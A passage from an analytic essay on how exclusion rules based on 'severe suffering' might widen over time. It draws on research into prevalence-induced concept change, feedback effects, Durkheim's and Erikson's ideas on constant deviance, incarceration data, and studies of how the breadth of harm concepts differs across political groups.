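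judgment = *w* × range position + (1 − *w*) × rank,

where range position runs from 0 (the mildest case) to 1 (the most extreme), rank is the share of cases that are milder, and *w* is the weight the person gives to range.

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and shunning scores 50 on a 100-point scale of severity, as it did in the ratchet example. If a tribunal's cases are spread evenly over the scale, shunning gets a judgment of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If 94 percent of the cases are milder than shunning, the judgment is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.72. Shunning now seems about as severe as a case scoring 72 did when cases were spread evenly, close to a harsh beating, which scores 75.

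Levari tested this explanation in 2022. According to Albrecht and Spektor, he made a category rarer while extending its range, so that the in-between cases kept the same relative position, and the shift shrank or disappeared. Under the formula, more extreme cases would counteract the shift because they lower the range position of milder ones. If the worst case the tribunal knows scores 200 instead of 100, the range position of shunning falls to 0.25 and the tribunal's judgment of it falls from 0.72 to about 0.60.

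This suggests that it matters whether officials remember the atrocities that led to the rule. Suppose they exclude every practice they judge to be above 0.70, every excluded practice disappears before the next review, and the remaining cases are always spread evenly. The table compares officials who forget those practices with officials who keep the worst torture in mind as the top of the scale.

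| | Threshold if officials forget | Threshold if officials remember |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 70 |
| After one review | 49 | 58 |
| After two reviews | 34 | 51 |
| After three reviews | 24 | 47 |
| Eventually | Approaches 0 | Approaches 40 |

Officials who forget lower the threshold by 30 percent each time, with no limit. Officials who remember never go below 40, because a practice at 40 scores only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70 even when it is the worst that remains. Both groups end up excluding communities that shun, but the second group takes longer. This extrapolates from experiments in which the mix of cases changed only once, though the sociologist Émile Durkheim imagined something similar in a whole society. It also assumes that people judge severity only by comparison, whereas a judge might have a fixed idea of what a broken bone means for a child.

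A rival explanation doesn't require people to track the overall mix of cases. Each judgment may depend on the last few cases and the answers a person gave to them. For example, an in-between dot may look bluer right after a very purple one. These effects occur even when the mix is steady, but when blue dots are rare, nearly every dot follows a purple one. A model of these short-term effects can account for the size of the shift in Levari's experiments with dots, faces and proposals. If this is the whole explanation, the shift should fade soon after severe cases return, and there might be hardly any shift in a tribunal that hears one case a month.

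Range-frequency theory doesn't settle how long the shift lasts either. Albrecht and Spektor point out that it could be a lasting change in the category or a passing effect of recent cases. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reproduced the colour effect twice, and both range-frequency theory and a model of shifting decision thresholds could predict its size. The mix of colours also changed how similar two colours seemed, even when people didn't have to sort them into categories, so the shift may be more than a change in which response people choose.

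### Why rarity should make a careful judge stricter

A judge who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would move in the opposite direction. Suppose each case gives the judge an impression of some strength. The impressions vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for cases outside the category and an average of *d′* for cases inside it. A larger *d′* means the two kinds are easier to tell apart. If *p* is the share of cases that belong to the category, the judge makes the fewest errors by including a case only when the impression is stronger than

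ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d′* + *d′*/2.

This is the point at which a case is equally likely to be inside or outside the category. A case inside the category is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as likely to produce an impression of strength *x* as a case outside it. Multiplying this ratio by *p*, setting the result equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *x* gives the formula.

With *d′* = 2, the best threshold is 1.0 when half the cases belong to the category and about 2.4 when only 6 percent do. If 60 of 1,000 cases are genuine, a judge who kept the old threshold would wrongly include about 149 cases and miss about 10. At the new threshold, the judge would wrongly include about 8 and miss about 39, reducing total errors from about 159 to 47.

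Missing 39 cases of torture out of 60 would be terrible, so a tribunal shouldn't just count errors. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the threshold changes by the natural logarithm of how many times worse it is, divided by *d′*. In the earlier example of taking a community's share because it shuns people, a wrong inclusion was nine times as bad as a wrong omission, which would raise the threshold by a further ln(9)/2, or about 1.1.

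People who search for rare targets become stricter about what they report. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, on tasks that ranged from finding a letter among similar letters to screening baggage and medical images. When targets were rare, people needed considerably more evidence before they reported one. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average effect.

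Searchers and Levari's students faced different kinds of uncertainty, though. A baggage screener knows what a gun is but not whether one is in the bag. The students could see each dot and had to decide whether its color counted as blue. Levari and colleagues accept that such questions have no objectively correct answer, so the students were inconsistent but not necessarily mistaken. A tribunal would face both kinds of uncertainty. As torture became rare, the tribunal might demand stronger proof that a prisoner had been tortured, but also be more willing to call a proven beating torture.

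### When people learn whether they were right

Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed the answers of 51 people who judged blue and purple dots online. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without it, and both times the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent. Once blue was rare, people called more of the dots blue without feedback, but fewer with it.

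Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are dots they wrongly called blue, so they become more cautious. In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Those who started with feedback stayed strict after it stopped and didn't widen the category when its clear cases became rare.

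In later studies, feedback also made people stricter, but people didn't always widen the category without it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a T among Ls. With feedback, they missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare. A separate group without feedback didn't miss more, but reported more targets that weren't there. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter as these cells became rarer, though the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly.

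Expertise may offer some protection against widening. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to diagnose a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were less willing. But X-ray experts have learned from cases with known outcomes, and it's unclear who would have comparable experience with the suffering of digital minds. There is less evidence about incentives. Caruso and colleagues mention reward as another influence on how people respond to rarity, but the $10 prizes in Levari's experiment remain the most direct test of how incentives affect widening.

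Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from their own and earlier results that people widen a category most reliably when they get no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for what counts. A tribunal that applied the sample rule would probably lack feedback and a clear standard, but it could know how common torture was if somebody published the figures. People who know that a target is rare often become stricter even without feedback, but the studies that found this used medical images, for which a standard exists. Levari's students widened "blue" even after being warned that blue dots would become less common, although nobody told them by how much.

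### Differences between people and subjects

Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, are not susceptible to this effect. Since judges are usually older than students, the Harvard experiments may exaggerate how strong the effect would be in court.

Whether people widen a category also depends on what they are judging. In research that Albrecht and Spektor review, people widened the category "overweight" when judging women's bodies but not men's. A purely statistical mechanism should produce the same result for both. Albrecht and Spektor suggest that media stereotypes may influence which categories shift. If existing attitudes affect which categories widen, that would support the stronger claim that exclusion rules grow to cover what people dislike, but a difference between judgments of women and men is very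 indirect evidence for this claim.

The finding about women's bodies is also less secure than it looked. In 2022 the psychologist Sean Devine and three colleagues showed computer-generated images of women's bodies to 419 young women. As the share of thin bodies rose from 50 to 94 percent, participants became more likely to call in-between bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats recently published psychology experiments, ran the study again in 2024 with 201 women and found no significant effect.

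Clearer Thinking doesn't regard this as strong evidence against the effect. The original design set the dividing line between thin and overweight bodies so low that nearly all the ambiguous images fell in the category that became rare. In the last 200 trials of the repeated experiment, ambiguous images made up only about 1 percent of what this group of participants saw. The estimated effect was in the expected direction but much smaller than before. Devine and his colleagues had also found no change in how women judged their own bodies. So people who apply a category more broadly in a laboratory task may not do the same in other judgments.

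### What could serve as feedback for the sample rule

Continuous feedback is seldom available outside a laboratory. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity cards, points out that if anyone knew the right answer in each case, there would be no need for a human screener. A card is either fake or not, and someone may later discover which, but people applying the sample rule may never agree whether a community's shunning caused "severe" suffering. Even the feedback about dots taught people a convention, since the researchers had chosen the midpoint of the colour range and treated it as the correct boundary.

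Courts do get feedback on their decisions. Appeal judges can overrule them, but appeal judges see the same changing mix of cases and might drift in the same direction. Public criticism would probably be one-sided, because a tribunal that overlooked a torture chamber would cause a scandal when the chamber was discovered, while the wrongful exclusion of a sect might go unnoticed. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast cancer screening experiment in which people received feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed, and became too willing to report cancer even though it was rare. One-sided feedback might therefore widen an exclusion rule more than no feedback would.

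A better source might be cases that somebody has already decided. Lyu and colleagues discuss adding images with known diagnoses to radiologists' ordinary work. The drafters of the sample rule could write a hundred descriptions of practices, record which ones they meant to exclude, and have later officials judge the descriptions without knowing which cases were tests. This would probably work better than a clause telling officials to be consistent, since the same instruction did not help Levari's students.

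People who think that widening is mostly moral learning would object, with some reason. If the drafters underestimated how much a harsh beating hurts a child, later officials who relied on the test cases would repeat the mistake. The cases could instead be used to flag changes. If officials began to exclude practices that the drafters had allowed, they would have to say what they had learned about the victims. If they could say only that worse practices had become rare, the change would look more like drift than learning.

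### A long-term field test

Ethics committees would be a good place to test whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory, because they regularly do the task that Levari's 84 students did for an hour. Researchers could recruit several hundred committees and send each one the same set of ambiguous proposals every year for a decade or more. To vary how common clear cases are, they could also add invented unethical proposals to the committees' workloads, reducing the number over time for some committees, chosen at random, and increasing it for others. The committees would have to agree in advance to receive invented proposals without knowing which ones were invented.

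The test would need many borderline proposals, since the body-size study had too few. Some committees should receive feedback and others none. Researchers would also have to keep the two groups separate, because people carry their strictness over from one task to the next, as *How one block of trials influences the next* discusses for judgments of skin lesions. Near the end, the researchers could restore the original mix of proposals and see whether the thresholds returned to where they started.

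If committees became stricter about ambiguous proposals only where clear violations had become rare, and relaxed again when violations returned, the laboratory effect would also occur in real institutions. If they became stricter everywhere at about the same rate, the cause would more likely be a general change in attitudes to harm, and restoring the original mix of cases would not reverse it.

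## Does a society condemn a constant amount of conduct?

In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895; English translation 1982), Durkheim argued that something like the effect of rarity, which psychologists later tested in the laboratory, happens to whole societies. He asked readers to imagine a monastery of perfect saints. Nobody there commits what outsiders would call a crime, but faults that an ordinary person would forgive cause as much scandal as crimes do elsewhere. If the saints have the power to punish, they will treat these faults as crimes.

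If every society condemns about the same amount of conduct however well people behave, the sample rule would keep excluding groups even when no torturers were left.

### What Durkheim claimed

Durkheim's main argument is that the moral feelings that prevent serious offences often make people condemn lesser ones too. He thought that murder could disappear only if horror of bloodshed grew among the people who might otherwise kill, and that it could not grow among them without growing in everyone else. Theft and dishonest contracts both offend people's respect for property, although theft offends it more. If this respect became strong enough to stop people from stealing, they would also be angrier about dishonest contracts, and might make them a crime. Durkheim believed this had already happened with violence. As respect for individual dignity increased, assaults became less common, and penal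 codes began to cover slander and insults. He added that rarity also strengthens a moral feeling, because people respect it more when nobody offends against it.

Durkheim's argument therefore depends largely on why there are no torturers. It suggests that if people have come to abhor torture, they will also be less tolerant of harsh beatings. Most of the argument doesn't apply if torture has stopped only because guards or machines prevent it. People who think widening is mostly moral learning could accept much of this, since someone who stops hitting others out of respect for them also has a reason to stop humiliating them.

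Durkheim also claimed that crime is useful. In an earlier book he described how neighbours in a small town gather after a scandal to share their indignation, which brings them closer together. In *The Rules* he added that if moral feelings were strong enough to prevent all crime, they would be too rigid to change. His example was Socrates, a criminal under Athenian law whose independence of thought prepared the way for a new morality that Athens needed.

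Neither benefit requires a fixed amount of crime. A town might get enough solidarity from one scandal a year. Durkheim reported that crime in France had risen by about 300 percent during the nineteenth century, and he suspected that most of this rise was unhealthy. He called crime normal only up to a certain level, which could differ between types of society.

Later writers turned this into a claim about how much deviancy a society recognises. OnTheIssues' *Pat Moynihan in Slouching Towards Gomorrah, by Robert Bork* (2003) reproduces a strict version from the American judge Robert Bork, in which a community of saints and a community of felons would behave very differently but recognise about the same amount of deviancy.

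### Counting Puritan offenders

In *Wayward Puritans*, Erikson (1966) looked in old court records for signs that a society condemns a constant amount of conduct. He gave two reasons to expect this. A community has a limited number of constables, courts and cells, so it can deal with only so many offenders, and its officials tend to define misconduct in a way that keeps these resources in use. If the police learned to prevent most of today's crimes, he thought, they would probably turn to conduct that nobody had previously treated as deviant. He also thought that removing offenders wouldn't reduce their number, because others would take their place, as England found when it shipped convicts to its colonies.

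Erikson counted the people convicted by the Essex County Court in Massachusetts Bay between 1651 and 1680. The court dealt with almost every kind of misconduct, from theft to wearing a silk hood, and neighbours readily reported one another. The table gives his results per 100 residents for each five-year period.

| Period | Convictions | People convicted | People convicted, leaving out Quakers |
|---|---|---|---|
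| 1651–1655 | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.56 |
| 1656–1660 | 5.29 | 3.50 | 2.63 |
| 1661–1665 | 6.46 | 3.64 | 2.89 |
| 1666–1670 | 5.38 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| 1671–1675 | 4.38 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 1676–1680 | 4.15 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

Convictions rose by half and then fell back, but the share of residents convicted hardly changed. The rise came from 51 Quaker sympathisers, whom the court convicted 383 times in total, mostly for missing church. While the court pursued them, it convicted fewer other people. Erikson couldn't tell whether the magistrates had started to overlook other offences or whether other people had committed fewer offences. Only the first would mean that the court had changed what it condemned.

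The stability is also more exact than the records can support. Erikson took the colony's population from estimates published in 1845 and worked out the county's share from tax and military levies. For the years after a destructive war in 1675, he "simply made a guess". He put the county's population in the last period at 7,500. If it was 8,500, the rate of people convicted falls from about 3.6 to 3.2, and if it was 6,500, it rises to 4.1. Either change is much larger than any difference between periods in his table. He also had to guess whether similar names belonged to the same person, since clerks spelled one man's name in at least fourteen ways and fathers often shared names with their sons.

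Erikson said that he was seeing whether the idea made sense, not testing it. In his own data, the court handled almost twice as many cases at the height of the Quaker crisis as before or after. It had therefore not been working at full capacity, which counts against one of his reasons for the idea. Court records from the neighbouring Plymouth Colony show change, not constancy, from 1633 to 1679. Even if the number of offenders had been constant, we couldn't tell from it whether the court had begun to punish milder conduct.

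### Constant punishment and the American prison boom

Nobody can count all the crimes in a society, since many go unreported. Blumstein and Cohen (1973), in *A Theory of the Stability of Punishment*, therefore proposed that the constant quantity is punishment. Suppose that *f*(*x*) describes how common conduct of severity *x* is, *C*(*x*) is the chance that someone who engages in it is convicted, and *g*(*x*) is how harsh the punishment is. If a society punishes everything above a threshold *B*, its total punishment is

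*a* = ∫ *g*(*x*) *C*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* above *B*.

Blumstein and Cohen argued that the amount of punishment in a stable society stays fairly constant. If people behave better, the society starts punishing conduct it used to tolerate. If they behave worse, it may accept more punishment for a while, stop punishing some minor offenses, or punish more leniently.

Blumstein and Cohen suggested that punishment is expensive and that a society risks its own stability if it brands too many of its members as deviant. These reasons explain why punishment would have a ceiling, but not why a well-behaved society would look for new people to punish, as it would have to for the sample rule to grow in a peaceful future. They relied on Durkheim to explain why it would.

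In Blumstein and Cohen's data, the United States held an average of 110 prisoners per 100,000 people from 1930 to 1970, with a standard deviation of only 8.9, although its population grew by more than half. Norway averaged 52.5 from 1880 to 1964, with a standard deviation of 8.2. But the American rate fell from about 121 in 1961 to 97 in 1970, while reported arrests rose by 31 percent over the decade. Blumstein and Cohen noted that the prisons were far from full, which we would not expect if officials define crime so as to fill the available cells, as Erikson suggested.

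David Rauma's critique, *Crime and Punishment Reconsidered*, argued that the American data didn't necessarily show stability even up to 1970, and that figures for prison admissions didn't support the theory either. Part of the difficulty is that a rate changing only a little each year can stay within a narrow band for decades without anything pulling it back to a normal level.

The rate then rose far above this band. It began to climb in the early 1970s and passed 500 per 100,000 in the 2000s, more than four times the average that Blumstein and Cohen had reported, before falling to about 350 by the early 2020s. Changes in crime are not enough to explain this departure from the theory. Violent crime rose until the early 1990s and then fell steeply, but imprisonment kept rising through most of both periods. In 1999, Blumstein himself and the statistician Allen Beck attributed most of the growth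 since 1980 to harsher sentencing and only a small part to more crime.

The best defence is that prisons are only one way to confine people. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt added patients in mental hospitals to prisoners and found that the combined rate around 2000 was close to its level in the mid-twentieth century. However, the combined rate had fallen far in between, and the two populations were quite different. Many of the patients in the 1950s were elderly, and a large share were women. We can learn very little about where either threshold lies from a theory that treats an old woman with dementia and a young man convicted of selling cocaine as equivalent cases of condemned deviance.

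### Deviancy defined down, and up

In 1993 two American writers used the idea to support opposite complaints. Daniel Patrick Moynihan (1993), a sociologist who had become a US senator, argued in *Defining Deviancy Down* that the country had more deviant behavior than it could "afford to recognize" and had responded by treating much of it as normal. He described three ways this happened. Some people redefined deviancy out of kindness, as when reformers closed mental hospitals. Others did so because they benefited, and he accused interest groups of this over single-parent families. People also got used to deviant behavior, as he thought Americans had done with violent crime.

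The hospitals are a poor example of his theory. New York's state institutions held 93,314 adults in 1955 and 11,363 in 1992. New drugs and an optimistic federal plan prompted the releases, and Moynihan conceded that there was no reason to think mental illness had increased before they began. He also wrote that Durkheim seemed never to have considered that a society might have too much crime, although Durkheim discusses that possibility in the chapter Moynihan was quoting. When Moynihan was writing, the United States was imprisoning more than three times as large a share of its people as in 1970, so it was condemning much more in at least one important respect.

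The columnist Charles Krauthammer replied later that year in an essay called *Defining Deviancy Up*. He agreed that Americans had normalized much deviant behavior but thought they were also treating ordinary behavior as deviant. In his view, campaigners had stretched "abuse" to cover much of family life and "rape" to cover unhappy sexual encounters, and universities were punishing students for their opinions.

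Both men could be right, since people can become more tolerant of one thing and less tolerant of another. A supporter of constancy might say that the two trends balance, but nobody measured whether they did. Without a measurement, a supporter could claim balance for any combination of widening and narrowing. Moynihan seems to have allowed for both, and The Glittering Eye's *There Will Be Social Deviants* quotes his conclusion that the process "adjusts upwards and downwards".

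The timing doesn't fit the theory well, though. Crime had risen for most of the previous thirty years, so a society that condemned a constant amount of conduct should have been raising its thresholds. If Krauthammer was right about the widening, something other than a shortage of crime was causing it. The cause might have been moral learning, which he refused to see in the change, or the deliberate campaigning he complained about.

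### If a society always condemned the worst tenth

If a society always condemned the same share of conduct, an exclusion rule's threshold would fall as people became gentler. Suppose that the severity of what different groups do is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that society condemns the worst tenth. The threshold is then 90. If every severity halves, the range becomes 0 to 50, and the threshold for the worst tenth falls to 45.

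On the scale used for the ratchet, torture scores 95, a harsh beating 75 and shunning 50. In the gentler future, nobody wants to torture captives or beat children, and shunning is the worst thing anyone does. A tribunal that kept the threshold at 90 would exclude no one, but one that always excluded the worst tenth would take away the shares of communities that shun. If severities halved again, the second tribunal's threshold would fall from 45 to 22.5.

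This example holds the share of groups condemned constant, whereas Blumstein and Cohen held total punishment constant. The difference matters if everyone above the threshold is punished in proportion to severity. In that case, after severities halve, society would have to lower the threshold to about 39 and condemn 21 percent of groups, not 10, to keep total punishment the same. An exclusion rule has only one penalty, so holding the share constant fits it better.

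The calculation does not single out views that the drafters dislike. If the drafters' own community shuns people who leave, it loses its share along with the others. But when the remaining differences in severity are small, officials may find it easier to decide that the community they dislike is worse.

Exclusion also differs from prison because it is permanent. Suppose groups don't change their behavior and the tribunal excludes the worst tenth of the remaining groups at each review. The threshold after *k* reviews is 100 × 0.9^*k*. Communities that beat their children lose their shares at the third review and those that shun at the seventh, and after 50 reviews only about half a percent of the original groups remain. The groups next in line would presumably stop the process long before then, so a constant rate of permanent exclusion would be very hard to sustain, even if a constant rate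 of imprisonment were possible.

### What is left of the idea

A weaker claim doesn't require the amount of condemned conduct to stay constant. In *The Power of the Normal* (2018), Sunstein drew on Levari's laboratory experiments to argue that people judge conduct partly by comparing it with what is common around them, so a merely bad act seems worse when terrible ones are rare. He described the direction in which judgments move, but not how far they move.

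The sample rule's results depend heavily on how far they go. In the gentler future, full adjustment would lower the threshold by 45 points, from 90 to 45. Nobody does anything that scores above 50, so the tribunal will exclude no one until the threshold has fallen by at least 40 points, or 89 percent of the way. If the threshold moves only a third of the way, it ends at 75. The lower threshold would matter if someone started to beat children harshly again, but until then every group would keep its share.

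The danger is that a partial adjustment might not stop. If each review closes a third of the remaining gap, the threshold goes from 90 to 75, then 65, and falls below 50 at the sixth review. We can't determine whether the adjustment is more likely to stop or continue from the laboratory experiments, which were too short, or from the historical records, which count offenders and prisoners but do not measure how severe the mildest punished conduct was.

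Erikson's point about officials who need something to do may be the most useful part of the theory, even though courts and prisons don't always fill up. Organisations sometimes find a new purpose when they achieve their original one. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and it turned to birth defects in 1958, after a vaccine had largely solved the problem. Few people would object to that change, but an enforcement office that had no torturers left to pursue would have the same reason to look for new work. The drafters could reduce this pressure by giving the job to judges and inspectors who have other duties, so that nobody would lose their job if a decade passed without an exclusion.

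## Whose harm concepts are broad?

The people who appoint the sample rule's judges may influence its reach as much as its drafters do. Two honest judges could agree about everything a community does to members who leave but disagree about whether it amounts to "severe suffering". One may have greater concept breadth, meaning that they count more borderline cases as examples of a concept at a given time. A large panel would average out random differences in breadth, but if breadth varies with politics or temperament, the rule's reach depends on who is chosen to judge, or to label examples for an AI system that enforces the rule.

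### Measuring concept breadth

McGrath and Haslam, in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, built a test of how broad a person's harm concepts are. They wrote 66 short descriptions of social situations, asked 350 Americans to judge them, and kept the 40 that worked best, ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, a fifteen-year-old's family moves to another state for his father's job, and "Danny is finding it hard to make friends at his new school." Participants rate from 1 to 6 how much they agree that this is an example of trauma. A higher average across all the descriptions means broader concepts.

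The scale's reliability was 0.89 in this first study. This statistic approaches 1 when a person's answers to different items are consistent. People who had a broad concept of one kind of harm also tended to have broad concepts of others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.47. For example, people who called mild teasing bullying were somewhat more likely to call mild distress a mental disorder.

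The reliability of 0.89 is high largely because the scale has many items. The average correlation between answers to any two descriptions was only 0.17, but with 40 descriptions the reliability is (40 × 0.17) ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.17) = 0.89. So the scale ranks people fairly consistently, but a person's answer about one borderline case is a poor guide to their answer about another. Someone choosing judges for the sample rule could probably predict how many communities a candidate would exclude more accurately than which ones.

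McGrath and Haslam then gave the scale to 301 other Americans and 341 psychology students in Australia, along with questions about politics and personality. The table shows how strongly several traits correlated with breadth. A dash means they didn't report the correlation.

| Trait | Americans | Australian students |
|---|---|---|
| Political liberalism | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Giving moral weight to harm | 0.44 | – |
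| Feeling concern for others (empathic concern) | – | 0.21 |
| Seeing things from another person's perspective | – | 0.01 |
| Tendency to negative emotions | – | 0.20 |
| Extending moral concern to more kinds of beings | – | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Age | −0.10 (not significant) | – |

Women had slightly broader concepts than men in both groups, by 0.18 points among the Americans and 0.27 among the students.

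These correlations are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means the more liberal of two randomly chosen people has the broader concepts about 63 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.16, this falls to 55 percent. Among the students, liberalism no longer predicted breadth once McGrath and Haslam took the other traits into account.

McGrath and Haslam measured moral concern by asking how much moral standing people gave to things such as dolphins and coral reefs. They found no significant relationship between moral concern and the breadth of people's harm concepts. A judge applying the sample rule may therefore read "severe" broadly and still read "beings" narrowly, excluding parents who beat their children but not farmers whose hens suffer.

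It is less clear why some people have broader concepts. Two earlier studies in *Concept Creepers*, by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, linked breadth mostly to prosocial traits such as empathy, but also to entitlement and vulnerability. On the newer scale, breadth correlated weakly with being upset by injustice to other people (0.18) and hardly at all with being upset by injustice to oneself (0.03). This may encourage people who think that widening is mostly moral learning, but a compassionate judge can still be wrong about whether someone suffered. *Public awareness of mental illness* compares breadth to a low threshold for detecting a signal, which is separate from how accurately a person judges.

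In *The words can harm scale*, Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured the belief that words can harm, which bears directly on the creed that others find demeaning. They asked 956 Americans how far they agreed with statements such as "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read". Agreement correlated with liberalism (0.29), self-reported empathy (0.32) and being female (0.19), and more strongly with support for censorship by people in authority (0.52). At least one censorship question was about shutting down right-wing websites, so hostility to the right may explain part of the last correlation. But the belief also predicted several attitudes to speech better than political ideology did, which suggests that a panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could still lean heavily towards one view of harmful speech.

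### Conservatives have broad concepts too

Liberals tend to emphasise bullying, prejudice and trauma. Harper and colleagues suspected that conservatives would have broader concepts of things that conservatives worry about, and tested this with 592 people in Britain in 2017 and 621 in the United States in 2021. They registered their plan for the American study in advance. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well 120 examples represented six categories. The categories were those three liberal topics and three conservative ones, which were sexual deviance, terrorism and personal responsibility (how far people such as refugees or gamblers were responsible for their own situation).

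Liberals and conservatives each had broader concepts of their own side's topics. For each additional point of conservative conviction, British participants rated examples of the liberal topics about 5.3 points lower and examples of the conservative topics about 4.1 points higher. The American differences were about twice as large, at 9.3 and 9.5 points. American conservatives gave acts of protest a median rating of 61 as terrorism, compared with 30 among liberals. For examples of sexism as prejudice, the medians were 36 among conservatives and 67 among liberals.

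There were several exceptions. Liberals had the broader concept of terrorism when the examples were bombings and shootings, but Harper and colleagues found no clear difference for leaks of secret data. Conservatives were less inclined than liberals to count illegal sexual interests as deviant, and more inclined to count ordinary misfortunes, such as smashing a phone screen, as trauma.

Some of these exceptions may come from how people used the slider. In 18 of the 24 groups of examples, British conservatives' median was closer to the middle of the scale than British liberals'. Conservatives rated shooting a politician lower than liberals did and a smashed phone higher, as people who avoid extreme answers would. In the American study, the two sides' medians were within about 5 points of each other on all of these exceptions apart from the leaks. Avoiding extreme answers can't explain the main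 American results, because the medians for protest and sexism are on opposite sides of the midpoint.

The symmetry in these categories does not quite extend to concepts of harm, however. When rating examples of gay and other non-heterosexual behaviour as sexual deviance, American conservatives gave a median of 59 and liberals gave 0. But someone can call such behaviour deviant without thinking it makes anybody suffer. Conservatives' broader concept of sexual deviance would affect the sample rule only if disapproval also led judges to perceive suffering.

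The two sides may also differ in whom they see as victims. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) reports twelve studies of whom people consider especially vulnerable to harm. Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and groups that oppress them, whereas conservatives thought vulnerability was spread more evenly among individuals. In one of the studies, described in PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, 400 people were given six scenarios, such as students burning an American flag and officials detaining illegal immigrants at the border. They rated how immoral each scenario was and how vulnerable its target was, including the flag. Early tests also showed that conservatives consider fetuses especially vulnerable.

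Such differences could affect how judges interpret "beings" in the sample rule more than how they interpret "severe". A judge who believes that fetuses can suffer might exclude every value system that permits abortion, while a colleague who has the same threshold for severity but doesn't share that belief would exclude none of them.

### Can empathy broaden a person's concepts?

*The Shifting Landscape of Harm* (Sherwood, 2025), a psychology dissertation, tested whether making people more empathetic would broaden their harm concepts, which a correlation between empathy and breadth doesn't show. In the experiment, an attempt to increase empathy had an overall effect on only one harm concept, prejudice. People who were already highly empathetic responded more to the attempt than others did.

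Moving testimony from someone whose family had shunned her might therefore widen the disagreement among a tribunal's judges instead of shifting them all in the same direction. Kahhale (2025) notes that victims' statements have affected penalties in some mock trials but not in others. *When empathy leads to aggression* (Camara, 2025) suggests that people who take a victim's perspective may judge the perpetrator more harshly and become readier to punish. A judge who did so might become more willing to take away a community's share, even if the judge's concept of severe suffering had stayed the same.

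There is better evidence that descriptions of the victim can change moral judgments. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* includes experiments in which researchers changed how vulnerable a target seemed, and participants' moral evaluations changed too. In *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026), Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, a management professor at the University at Buffalo, says that messages or media coverage emphasising a target's vulnerability could have this effect. Advocates before a tribunal would certainly try to influence its judgment this way. But changing how people judge one target is not the same as broadening their concepts generally, and neither set of experiments shows how long the change lasts.

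### Why differences between people are not evidence of creep

Most of this research compares people at a single time, so it can't show whether anyone's concepts have widened. Suppose liberals score 4.4 on the breadth scale and conservatives 3.9. If everyone gained half a point over thirty years, the gap would stay the same. The average could also rise from 4.1 to 4.2 without anyone's concepts changing, if liberals grew from 40 to 60 percent of the population.

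Age comparisons give no clear evidence that older people have kept the narrower concepts they grew up with. McGrath and Haslam found no significant relationship between age and the breadth of harm concepts, and in Sherwood's research the older group was more supportive of broad concepts. Older people may have updated their concepts along with everyone else. Harper and colleagues' two surveys were more than four years apart, but they were also in different countries, so the larger gap in the second could reflect American politics rather than the passage of time.

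An exclusion rule could still widen because of stable differences in how broadly people define harm. If a government replaced judges who have narrow concepts of harm with judges who have broad ones, communities that practice shunning could lose their shares even though no judge had lowered their own threshold. The next government could reverse this, so the rule might alternately widen and narrow rather than only widen. But exclusions are permanent, so each side's exclusions would remain after it lost power.

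### Two rules for a mixed panel

One response is to appoint judges from both sides. Whether this narrows the rule depends on how the panel makes decisions. The table uses Harper and colleagues' results to give a rough comparison of how many groups of examples different panels would include. It covers the 20 groups that remain after excluding personal responsibility, which isn't a kind of wrong. It assumes that a typical liberal or conservative would include a group if their side's median rating is at least 50.

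| Panel | American medians | British medians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals only | 15 | 16 |
| Conservatives only | 14 | 17 |
| Mixed, everyone must agree | 12 | 16 |
| Mixed, anyone can add a group | 17 | 17 |

With the American medians, a mixed panel that had to agree would include fewer groups than a panel drawn from either side. It would leave out sexism, homophobia and religious discrimination, which only the liberals would include, and protest and non-heterosexual behaviour, which only the conservatives would include. But if any member could add a group, the mixed panel would include more groups than either side alone. With the British medians, the two rules differ only on protest, so the choice of rule matters much more when the sides are far apart.

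Larger panels make both rules more extreme. If ten judges decide independently, and each has a 98 percent chance of recognising a case of torture as severe suffering, all ten will agree only 82 percent of the time. A rule that requires unanimity would therefore let nearly one torturer in five keep a share. If each judge has a 5 percent chance of thinking that a demeaning creed causes severe suffering, a rule that requires only one vote would exclude the creed 40 percent of the time. Requiring eight votes out of ten would exclude nearly all the torturers and hardly ever exclude the creed. But it would protect a creed from a side that dislikes it only if that side had fewer than eight seats.

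Another weakness of requiring agreement is that judges can trade votes. A liberal judge might agree to exclude a traditional church if a conservative judge agreed to exclude a sexually permissive commune. Both would consider this a good bargain, and the panel would unanimously exclude everything that either side wanted to exclude. Trading is harder if each case goes to a different panel, chosen by lot.

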